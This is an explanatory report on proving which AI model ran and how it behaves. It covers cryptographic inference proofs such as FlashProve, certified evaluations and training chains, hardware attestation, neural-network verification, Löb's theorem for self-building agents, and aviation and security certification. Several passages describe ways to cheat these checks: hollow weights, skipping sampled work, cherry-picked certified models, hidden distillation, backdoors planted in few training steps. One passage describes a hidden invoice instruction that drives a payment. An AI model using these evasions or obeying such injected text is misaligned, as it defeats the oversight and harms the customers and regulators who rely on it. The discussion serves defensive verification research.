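Random checks make the certificate short. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check that A times B equals C, the checker can choose a random column of numbers r and compare A·(B·r) with C·r:

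```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |    r = |  1 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |        | 10 |

B·r       = (65, 87)
A·(B·r)   = (239, 543)
C·r       = (239, 543)
```

If the 50 in C had been 51, the last number would have been 553, and the check would have failed. A wrong C can pass by luck, but with p possible values for each entry of r, the chance is at most 1 in p. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing C the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million.

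A customer can't check directly which model ran, because the weights are secret. Many systems, including *Sable* (2026), use the sumcheck protocol. Each round replaces a claim about a long sum with a claim about a sum half as long, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. At the end the checker needs only a few values, and the commitment lets the developer reveal those without revealing the rest. In a zero-knowledge version, random numbers mask anything that could reveal the weights.

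The developer must not know the random choices before committing. To avoid sending messages back and forth, the software usually calculates them from the commitment. A dishonest developer could then try one commitment after another until one produced favorable choices, so designers make such choices extremely rare.

A certificate covers one run, while the Lean theorem `day_safe` covers every possible day of spending. A certificate also has a tiny chance of being wrong, and it is reliable only if nobody can break the underlying cryptography. But software can produce one without any reasoning by the model.

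### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. According to Enter.co's *FlashProve*, a regulator could also require a company to prove that it serves only approved models.

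Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100, a data-centre graphics chip, can prove about 110 tokens per second. The certificate for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. That is longer than proving the request takes, but checking doesn't need a graphics chip. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

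Proving took about 72 times as much time per GPU as running the model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that these figures compare proving with processing a prompt. Models generally need more GPU time to write a token than to read one, so the ratio should be lower when the comparison includes writing a long reply.

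According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the next token in a fixed way.

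Commercial models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. On a typical computer, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, while (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1. These differences can change which word a model picks. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser match, which would give customers less assurance. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reported that Anthropic had no plans to deploy FlashProve.

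### What the team proved in Lean

A mistake in such a protocol could let someone forge certificates. Lean's page on *ArkLib*, a library for verifying these protocols, describes their security proofs as long and intricate. The FlashProve team therefore used Lean to prove that its protocol is sound, zero-knowledge and complete (an honest developer's certificate passes).

The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The fast verifier for everyday use is in C++ and has no such proof, although the two agreed on every test. The program that produces the certificates has no formal proof either. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights. Infobae adds that the time it takes to produce a certificate could reveal something about the weights. According to Song, the zero-knowledge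 proof covers single requests but not yet batches.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. A person has to compare them, much as with the spending gate in the theorem and the one that handles payments.

AI can help with the formal proofs, though the certificates don't require it. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal, a co-author of FlashProve, describes using Claude to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. The theorems rested on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. Dalal found the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but said it does not replace peer review.

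### How other systems compare

The figures below come from Song, Infobae, Help Net Security and an announcement by Polyhedra (2025), the company that developed zkPyTorch. The systems used different models and hardware, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress.

| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | one proof in 803 seconds on an A100 graphics chip |
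| zkPyTorch (March 2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | about 150 seconds per token on one processor core |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours |
| Attestable (August 2026) | a different model | 53 to 77 tokens per second |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 110 tokens per second on an H100 |

Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders can't easily check its figures. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable handles up to 16,000 tokens and calls its own benchmarks alpha results.

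The systems also differ in what they prove. DeepProve, from the company Lagrange, proves every generated token in a reply. In its main benchmark, FlashProve checked only one generated token per request, though Ticong reports that checking all of them did not measurably change its speed. Sable can prove a sequence of 16,384 tokens, including the random choice of words, on a single graphics chip, but it does not keep the weights secret.

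*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system that needs no trusted setup. In a trusted setup, which some older methods require, someone generates secret numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge certificates, a risk that a regulator would want to avoid.

Song's own system proves only a random sample of the computation, and it allows for rounding in floating-point arithmetic. The provider must first commit to a record of the whole run. If at least half of the work is bad, each sampled piece has at least a 50% chance of exposing it, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a cheating provider might make 2⁶⁴ attempts, which would raise its chance of success to about 1 in 2 trillion.

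But a provider who skips slightly less than half of the work can pass every time. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth takes 691 samples instead of 105, which is roughly 6.6 times as much work to check. Song's guarantee also excludes small changes to a reply, and changing one digit can turn a spending agent's payment of 300 into 900.

Proving even a sample of replies takes a lot of computation. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Song needed about 570 seconds to prove a reply that took 5.5 seconds to generate. A provider could reduce the computation by proving only 1% of replies, chosen after it has committed to all of them. Song works alone and the paper has not been peer reviewed, so these results need independent checks.

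### Proving an evaluation score

A valid certificate doesn't show that the committed model is any good. Song describes the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which a provider fills a large architecture with weights that are mostly zero or so regular that the computation becomes trivial. Customers who pay for the large model then get valid certificates for the work of a tiny one.

Someone therefore has to connect the fingerprint to a model that has passed an evaluation. If the evaluator has the weights, it can calculate the fingerprint itself. Otherwise, the developer can prove the model's score. The developer commits to the weights before seeing the questions, runs the model on them and produces a certificate for each answer. A further certificate shows that the marking and counting were correct. The certificates together could show that the model with this fingerprint answered at least 9,000 of 10,000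 questions correctly, without revealing its weights.

Researchers have worked on this with small language models. For a larger one, FlashProve's speed suggests that one H100 would take about 26 hours to prove 10,000 question-and-answer pairs of 1,024 tokens each. That is practical, but many important safety tests are much longer, such as those in which an agent works on a computer for hours.

A certified score can also mislead. A developer might train 50 versions of a model and certify only the one that scored best. To prevent that, the evaluator could require developers to register every attempt in advance. Marking is another difficulty. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but if another AI model judges whether an answer is dangerous, that model's run needs a certificate too, and its judgement may still be wrong.

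### Proving how a model was trained

Training is a long series of small changes to the weights. In its simplest form, each step looks like this:

```
W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(W(t), B(t))
```

W(t) is the model's weights after t training steps, and B(t) is the next batch of training data. The function g calculates how each weight affects the model's error on that batch, and η sets the size of the change to the weights.

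A developer could commit to the data, the starting weights and the procedure, then certify each training step. If each certificate starts from the weights the previous one ended with, the chain shows that the declared training produced the final model. The developer could also prove facts about the data, for example that no document contains a gene sequence on a forbidden list.

The chain could also establish how much computation the run used. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

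Cost is the main obstacle. If proving how a model was trained multiplied the cost as much as FlashProve does, the proof would add $7 billion to a $100 million training run. Published systems have handled inference and light fine-tuning, but not the full training of a leading model.

Checking a random sample of training steps would take less computation, and it would almost certainly catch a developer who used undeclared data in a tenth of the steps. But someone who wants to plant a backdoor may need to corrupt only a few steps. If one step in a million is corrupted, checking 1,000 at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

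Even a complete chain covers only the training run it describes. A developer could secretly train a much larger model, use its answers as training data for a smaller one, and certify only the smaller run. To enforce a limit on all training, inspectors would also have to account for the computers.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that the technical tools for verifying an international agreement to pause training are not ready. He isn't a specialist and relied heavily on AI for his research. A pause today would probably require countries to shut down data centres, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed shut. Better tools could allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

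### Cheaper evidence, more trust

Hardware attestation takes far less computation. A suitable chip contains a secret key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip loads the model into protected memory, calculates a fingerprint of the model and the software, and signs the fingerprint with the key. The customer checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.

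According to Song, this reduced an H100's output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. It also works with the floating-point arithmetic that providers already use. noze mentions schemes from Google and from Anthropic, which worked with the security firm Pattern Labs.

The customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys, the chip's internal software and the chip's resistance to tampering. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could sign a false statement about any model. This is a serious risk if the data centre's owner is the one being inspected, because the owner can take the chip apart. Two rival states might also disagree about whose chips to trust. A cryptographic proof can be checked without trusting the chip that produced it, though the checker's own computer still has to work properly.

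An auditor who has the weights can use an even simpler check. In Ong and Ferrante's *TOPLOC*, the provider records 258 bytes of the model's internal values for every 32 new tokens. The auditor runs the model on the same text and compares the values, allowing for rounding. The record for 1,024 tokens takes up about 8 kilobytes, compared with 18.78 megabytes for FlashProve. But if a company keeps its weights secret, its customers can't repeat the check and have to trust the auditor.

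A regulator could require hardware attestation for every reply and cryptographic proofs for a few. It should choose those few only after the provider has committed to its records. Otherwise, the provider could use the approved model for those replies alone.

### The right model can still break the rule

The certificate will still be valid if the approved model follows a hidden instruction in an invoice and asks to pay 5,000. One use UA.News mentions is for a company to prove that a leading model reviewed its code, but the model may still have missed a serious flaw.

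Providers often add hidden instructions to the customer's prompt, and these can make an approved model behave quite differently. According to Song, FlashProve doesn't cover these instructions. Song's design includes them in the commitment, so the provider can't change them unnoticed. But the commitment doesn't reveal their contents, so a regulator would still have to inspect them.

To rule out forbidden requests in advance, a developer would need a proof about the network's behaviour on all inputs.

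## What can be proved about the behaviour of the network itself?

A proof about the network itself would show that its outputs satisfy a rule on every permitted input. Researchers can already produce such proofs for small networks that read a few numbers. Suppose a company replaced its spending agent with a tiny network that reads the remaining budget and an invoice amount, then outputs a payment. Existing tools could probably prove that the payment never exceeds the budget, or find a case where it does. A language model reads text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Proofs about language models have reached GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but even there they cover only changes too slight to replace a single word of the prompt.

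### Following bounds through a network

A neural network consists mostly of weighted sums and a few simple functions. The most common of these functions in this research is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. A verifier can prove something about all permitted inputs at once with a method called bound propagation. It starts with the range of permitted inputs and calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, until it has a range for the output. If the top of that range is below the rule's limit, the rule holds for every permitted input.

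The calculated ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1, because it uses only the range of each neuron, 0 to 1, and ignores that both depend on the same x. In a real network thousands of neurons share their inputs, so this error arises at every layer and can grow from one layer to the next.

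Better methods keep track of x. The strongest tools enclose each neuron between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so both lines are x and the difference is exactly 0. But if x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the lines have to enclose a function with a bend in it:

```
x/2  ≤  ReLU(x)  ≤  (x + 1)/2
```

The gap between these lines is always 1/2, so the calculated range for the difference is −1/2 to 1/2. The tool can choose the slope of the lower line, and 1/2 is the best choice here. With a slope of 0 or 1, the range would be −1 to 1 again.

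Branching removes the remaining error. If x is at most 0, both neurons output 0. If x is at least 0, both output x. The difference is 0 in both cases, which together cover every permitted x. A tool that works this way splits any case whose bounds are too loose, calculates new bounds for each part, and repeats the process on the parts it hasn't settled.

### Why splitting can take forever

Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) combinations of on and off neurons. Tools avoid most of these because the bounds often show that a neuron is always on or always off for the inputs in question.

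No known shortcut works for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Such a puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this expression needs only one ReLU neuron:

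```
1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))
```

A neuron can represent one clause of a logic puzzle, with an output of 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Other neurons can check that every input is exactly 0 or 1. If a verifier proves that the clauses can never all equal 1 at once, it has proved that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built on this idea. The benchmark can test verifiers for bugs because its designers know in advance which puzzles have solutions.

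Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Another benchmark in the competition uses image classifiers trained to give the same answer when every colour value changes by up to 2/255, which is barely visible. One of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier proved that the answer was correct and that no such change could alter it. A wider version of the network classified 85.4% of images correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3%. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 14% of images for the wider network, compared with 7% for the narrower one. For changes of up to 8/255, the narrower design was 57.2% accurate, and the verifier proved its answers for 35.5% of images.

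### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers at VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

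The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Many tasks were easy enough for a deliberately minimal tool, which settled 1,551.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 tasks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which shows that AI can already help people build verifiers. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, although its method of splitting cases may be new.

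The benchmark closest to a safety proof for a whole system is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. The properties to be proved cover whole ranges of situations. When researchers first verified them, single proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes for each proof. Another benchmark requires proofs over every state of a simple control system with two to six variables.

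The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but each property to be proved about it concerns only one photograph and changes to some or all of that photograph's 150,528 colour values. Proving that the network recognises every photograph of a dog would require a formal definition of "photograph of a dog", which nobody has.

Proofs about networks that classify language have the same problem. One benchmark uses a classifier that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. The verifier checks every point in a box around the numbers for several paraphrases of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any paraphrase that falls outside the box.

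A verdict from these tools is also weaker evidence than a proof that Lean has checked. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did so once, and one tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. A false claim that a property holds can go unnoticed if no tool finds the counterexample, so the designers of one benchmark hid counterexamples in it. Rounding adds further uncertainty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks round their results. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require a proof with each claim that a property holds, so that users could check the proof with a smaller program instead of having to trust the whole verifier, as they do now.

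### How far this reaches into language models

Language models are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of simple ReLU networks. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each token influences the others. It multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, so errors in their bounds multiply too. The competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images uses networks with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

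Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a related method on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They believe this is the first reported end-to-end verification of a model that size. GPT-2 turns each token into a list of numbers, and they tried to prove facts about the model's attention heads, the units that carry out attention, that would hold even if all of these numbers varied slightly. They tested two heads in the first layer that earlier researchers had identified as picking out a repeated name, using 60 sentences and letting each number change by up to 0.0005. For one head, they proved that the token receiving most attention stayed the same in all 60 sentences. For the other, they could prove this for only one sentence.

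This is useful to people who study how models work, because ordinary inspection had put both heads in the same category. It is far from proving compliance, because the property concerns the inside of the model and not what it writes. The result also doesn't cover replacing even a single word, since changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which are larger than those in the example, are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

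The proofs for the first layer are complete, but results for deeper layers depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and then increased by a safety factor. They call all their results sound, and a search of 450 cases found no counterexamples. The estimate could still be too low, however, so the results for deeper layers are strong evidence rather than proofs. They also have a formula that avoids sampling, but it gives looser bounds. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, although an attack could break only about 9%. Each case took about 45 minutes. Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the FlashProve tests, is more than 1,000 times as large.

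Some of the practical limits are easing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt methods from the training of large models to spread a verifier's data over several graphics chips, because standard verifiers have to fit it all on one. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, calculate tighter bounds for transformers than earlier methods do, and the advantage grows with the number of layers. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, propose formal certificates of fairness, because replacing a word with a synonym can change a model's prediction.

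The statement "This model never writes a forbidden request" is usually false, so more memory and tighter bounds can't help prove it. The last step of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. If the software picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, any text can appear, even if only rarely. An operator who wants a proof has to either stop the software from choosing unlikely tokens or settle for a limit on the probability of the model writing a forbidden request.

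For a single prompt, a verifier can calculate limits on the probability of a forbidden reply by exploring the possible replies as a tree. If the forbidden replies found so far have a total probability of 0.1% and the unexplored branches have a total of 0.4%, the probability of a forbidden reply is between 0.1% and 0.5%. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) both aim to give guarantees about probabilities. But limits calculated for one prompt don't apply to others, and an attacker can choose a prompt that the verifier hasn't checked.

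### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Most verifiers use a network's weights without any explanation of what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the weights, what algorithm a network follows. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether this understanding could make proofs shorter.

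Researchers trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Only about 17 million inputs are possible, so the simplest proof is to run each network on all of them. This establishes each network's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. But adding a fifth number would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

The networks use a simple method. They give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. If the input contains 50 and 53, for example, the 53 gets about 40 times as much attention.

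Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to shorten the calculation. They showed that a network must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, so they only had to check those. For even shorter proofs, they replaced parts of the network with simplified versions and assumed that whatever the simplification left out would cause as much error as possible. The table gives averages over all 151 networks.

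| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and the path that bypasses it | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on what was left out | 2^22 | 0.0003% |

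The networks are the same in every row, so only the guarantee gets weaker. The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. After that, even small reductions in computation weaken the guarantee a lot. The guarantees were stronger where the simplified version was closer to the real network, so a weak guarantee can be a sign that researchers have misunderstood something about the network.

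Noise blocked further compression. The weights contained small leftover numbers that followed no pattern anyone could find. Suppose 10,000 small errors each add or subtract 1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 100. But unless someone can explain why they cancel, the proven bound has to allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified the matrices behind the attention calculation one by one. Each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Their networks had only one layer, and in a deep network the errors can compound at every layer.

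Later work has extended the method to other small tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a general way to grade explanations of a network. A program takes the weights and an explanation, and calculates a level of performance that the network is certain to reach. A better explanation gives a higher level or a shorter calculation. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained meaningful guarantees for transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock) and on related problems in algebra. That paper looks for features that several layers share, which should make proofs easier. It leaves a formal compact proof for future work, and identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main obstacle for larger models.

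### Would better AI provers remove the obstacle?

AI provers should help a great deal with writing these proofs. A team of agents that can formalise Fermat's Last Theorem can probably write the kind of argument that Gross and colleagues worked out by hand, and try many explanations of the same network.

Better provers can't find a short proof if none exists. Gross and colleagues speculate that, in many cases, there is no short, human-understandable explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, better provers would have the same difficulty with these errors.

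However, a proof doesn't have to be short enough for people to read, because software can check it. A proof about a network with 400 billion parameters could take several steps for each parameter and still be feasible, but it would be infeasible if its length grew with the number of possible prompts. Nobody knows which of these is closer to what a useful rule about a large language model would require, and experiments on one-layer networks can't settle it.

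Developers could avoid the question by changing the network or the guarantee. They could train language models to be easy to verify, as they already do with small image classifiers, but those classifiers lose accuracy, which suggests that language models would lose a significant amount too. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of how errors typically combine. That might be enough for ordinary use, but it would give less protection against attackers, who look for atypical inputs.

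### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A behavioural property concerns what a program does rather than how its text is written.

The spending limit shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever pay out more than 1,000. For any program P that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs P and then pays 5,000. The new program breaks the limit if P eventually finishes, and obeys it if P runs forever. The checker could therefore tell which programs finish. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

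The theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs. It still allows a proof that one particular program obeys the limit, such as `day_safe` for the gate, and a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a single run of a neural network. A network that reads at most 1,000 tokens and produces one more always carries out a limited calculation. Running it on every possible prompt would in principle show how it behaves, but there are too many prompts to do this in practice. An agent is closer to the programs the theorem covers if it runs the model in a loop and keeps notes in files that can grow without limit. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) compares types of transformer with simpler models of computation that theorists already understand, to predict what each design can and cannot do. Such comparisons may also show which questions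 about a design an algorithm can answer.

### When a system reasons about its own proofs

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal logic can't prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic and has a definite list of axioms or rules for producing them. Lean, for example, can't prove that its own logic never leads to `False` unless that logic is inconsistent. The correctness proof for con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, doesn't violate this theorem because it assumes that set theory is consistent.

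A system can prove important things about itself. An agent could open its own source code, find the spending gate and prove `day_safe` about it. The theorem is about totals and lists of requests, so it doesn't matter that the code belongs to the system that wrote the proof. A system can prove in the same way that the rest of its code meets a fixed specification, provided it can find the proof.

The difficulty starts when the specification mentions the system's own proofs. An agent might want to establish that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem (1955) shows how little of this is possible. Let L be a logic of the kind Gödel's theorem covers, and let P be any statement:

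```
If L proves "if L proves P, then P",
then L proves P.
```

So L can vouch for its own proofs of P only when it can prove P anyway. The argument has five steps:

1. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a statement S that means "If L proves S, then P."
2. A proof of S in L could be turned into a proof of P. Since L can also prove that S has a proof, it has both halves of "If L proves S, then P" and can put them together. L can follow this reasoning, so L proves "If L proves S, then L proves P."
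3. By assumption, L proves "If L proves P, then P." Together with the previous step, this gives "If L proves S, then P."
4. That is S itself, so L has now proved S.
5. L can confirm that it has proved S. It therefore proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is `False`. "If L proves `False`, then `False`" means that L is consistent, so a logic that proved its own consistency would also prove `False`. A version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited time and memory, so running on a finite computer doesn't by itself exempt an AI system from it.

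*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to AI systems that build their own successors. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in L that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor's actions aren't known in advance, so the agent must prove in general that if the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. If the agent could prove this for every action, Löb's theorem would let it prove that every action is safe, including a payment of 5,000. A consistent agent therefore can't approve even an exact copy of itself in this way. The paper calls this the Löbian obstacle.

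The copy may be safe, since it has the same code and obeys the same rule, but the agent can't prove that the copy is safe in L, the logic they both use. The agent could build a successor with a weaker logic that L can prove sound, but that successor would need an even weaker logic for its own successor, and so on.

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch conditions under which agents of that kind, which choose whatever has the best expected result, keep their properties over time. These results are about idealised agents, and someone would still have to show that a trained network behaves like one.

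### Keeping the checker outside

An AI system can submit a proof about a particular program to a kernel that it can't alter, and the kernel checks the proof. If the system later builds a successor, the successor submits its own proofs to the same kernel. A regulator therefore doesn't need the system to prove that its own reasoning is sound, and nobody has to prove in advance that every future version will reason correctly.

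The people who run the kernel still have to assume that its logic is sound, because Gödel's theorem means that they can prove this only by relying on some other assumption. Mathematicians also assume soundness whenever they use Lean, and bugs in the kernel or mistakes in the specification are much more likely to cause problems than unsound logic. The arrangement fails if the AI system can replace the kernel or change its axioms, because somebody would then have to show that the new version is as trustworthy as the old one.

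Löb's theorem can also limit what a gate's designer can prove. The spending gate only adds and compares numbers, so the proof that it works doesn't involve other proofs. A gate might instead install any program that has a valid safety proof. To prove that this gate installs only safe programs, its designer has to show that every safety proof it accepts has a true conclusion. If the gate accepts proofs in Lean's logic, this can't be proved in Lean. The designer could have the gate accept only proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which Lean can prove sound. Moving to a weaker logic once is enough because the gate doesn't build further gates.

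Refusing to run unproved systems is a similarly practical way to deal with Rice's theorem. The regulator only has to check the proofs it receives, rather than work out whether every program is safe. It rejects everything else, including some safe programs whose developers could not find a proof. That may be acceptable for ordinary software, but if the rule demanded a proof about a network's replies to every possible prompt, the regulator would currently have to reject every large language model.

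## Could the law require proofs of compliance?

A law could require proofs about parts of an AI system, such as the gate that limits an agent's spending, but it can't usefully require a proof about everything a language model might say. Regulators already accept such proofs for aircraft software and security products. AI laws mostly require tests, documents and reports.

### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities certify software against a standard called DO-178 in the United States and ED-12 in Europe. The standard sets objectives for each stage of development, and manufacturers must produce evidence of meeting them. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. A supplement added in December 2011, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some tests.

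Airbus had already done this for parts of the critical software on its A380, A350 and A400M aircraft. Engineers normally test each small function in a program separately. Airbus engineers instead wrote down in logic what a function may assume about its inputs and what its outputs must satisfy. They then wrote the function in the programming language C and used a tool to try to prove that the code met the requirement. According to Moy and Ledinot, this took less effort overall than testing, mainly because the tool could repeat the proof after each change.

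Testers usually measure how much of the code their tests have run. Unused code can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or a feature that nobody asked for. A proof gives no such measure, so DO-333 requires four other checks:

- The engineers have proved every requirement and justified every assumption.
- The requirements state what the software must do for every possible input.
- Data flows only where the design allows it to.
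- The program contains no code that serves no requirement.

The theorem `day_safe` alone would fail the check that covers every input, because it doesn't state what the gate must do with a request that fits the budget. The last check relies partly on people reading the code to find passages that can never run. A tool that reported every such passage would also raise too many false alarms to be useful.

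Airbus still tests the assembled software, including its timing and how it works with the hardware. Its engineers also analyse the compiled code to show that the compiler preserved what they proved about the C version. Joyce (2011) states in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that some testing is always necessary, even with the most comprehensive use of formal methods.

The supplement also requires engineers to show that their formal model is a safe simplification. Joyce gives the example of a controller that turns the power on after input x and off after input z. Suppose a third input, y, can also turn the power on, but an engineer leaves it out of the model. The model might then imply that the power stays off after z until the next x. An electrician who relied on that proof could touch a live wire. A safe simplification would have to allow for the power to come back on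 at any time after z.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts this kind of evidence but does not require it. Its guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), calls the standard and its supplements an acceptable way to show compliance, "but not the only means". A manufacturer that chooses this way must follow the guidance in full and can't use the supplement on proofs without the main standard.

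### Security products

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, go further and require formal methods at the top two of their seven levels. According to the Common Criteria (2022), a developer seeking level 6 must supply a formal model of selected security policies. Level 7 adds formal descriptions of what the product does and of its high-level design. The developer must show that these descriptions correspond to each other, but level 7 doesn't require a formal proof about the finished code.

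Testing is also stricter at level 7, where evaluators confirm all of the developer's test results instead of only a sample, as at level 6. At both levels, evaluators look for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit. The Common Criteria describe level 7 as practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality". The international edition of April 2026 kept the seven levels, according to iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026).

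Aviation lets a proof replace some tests, whereas security certification requires both the proof and the tests. The stricter approach suits AI agents better because people will attack them, and an attacker can exploit anything the formal model leaves out. A spending gate, unlike a language model, would also be narrow enough for level 7.

### What AI laws ask for

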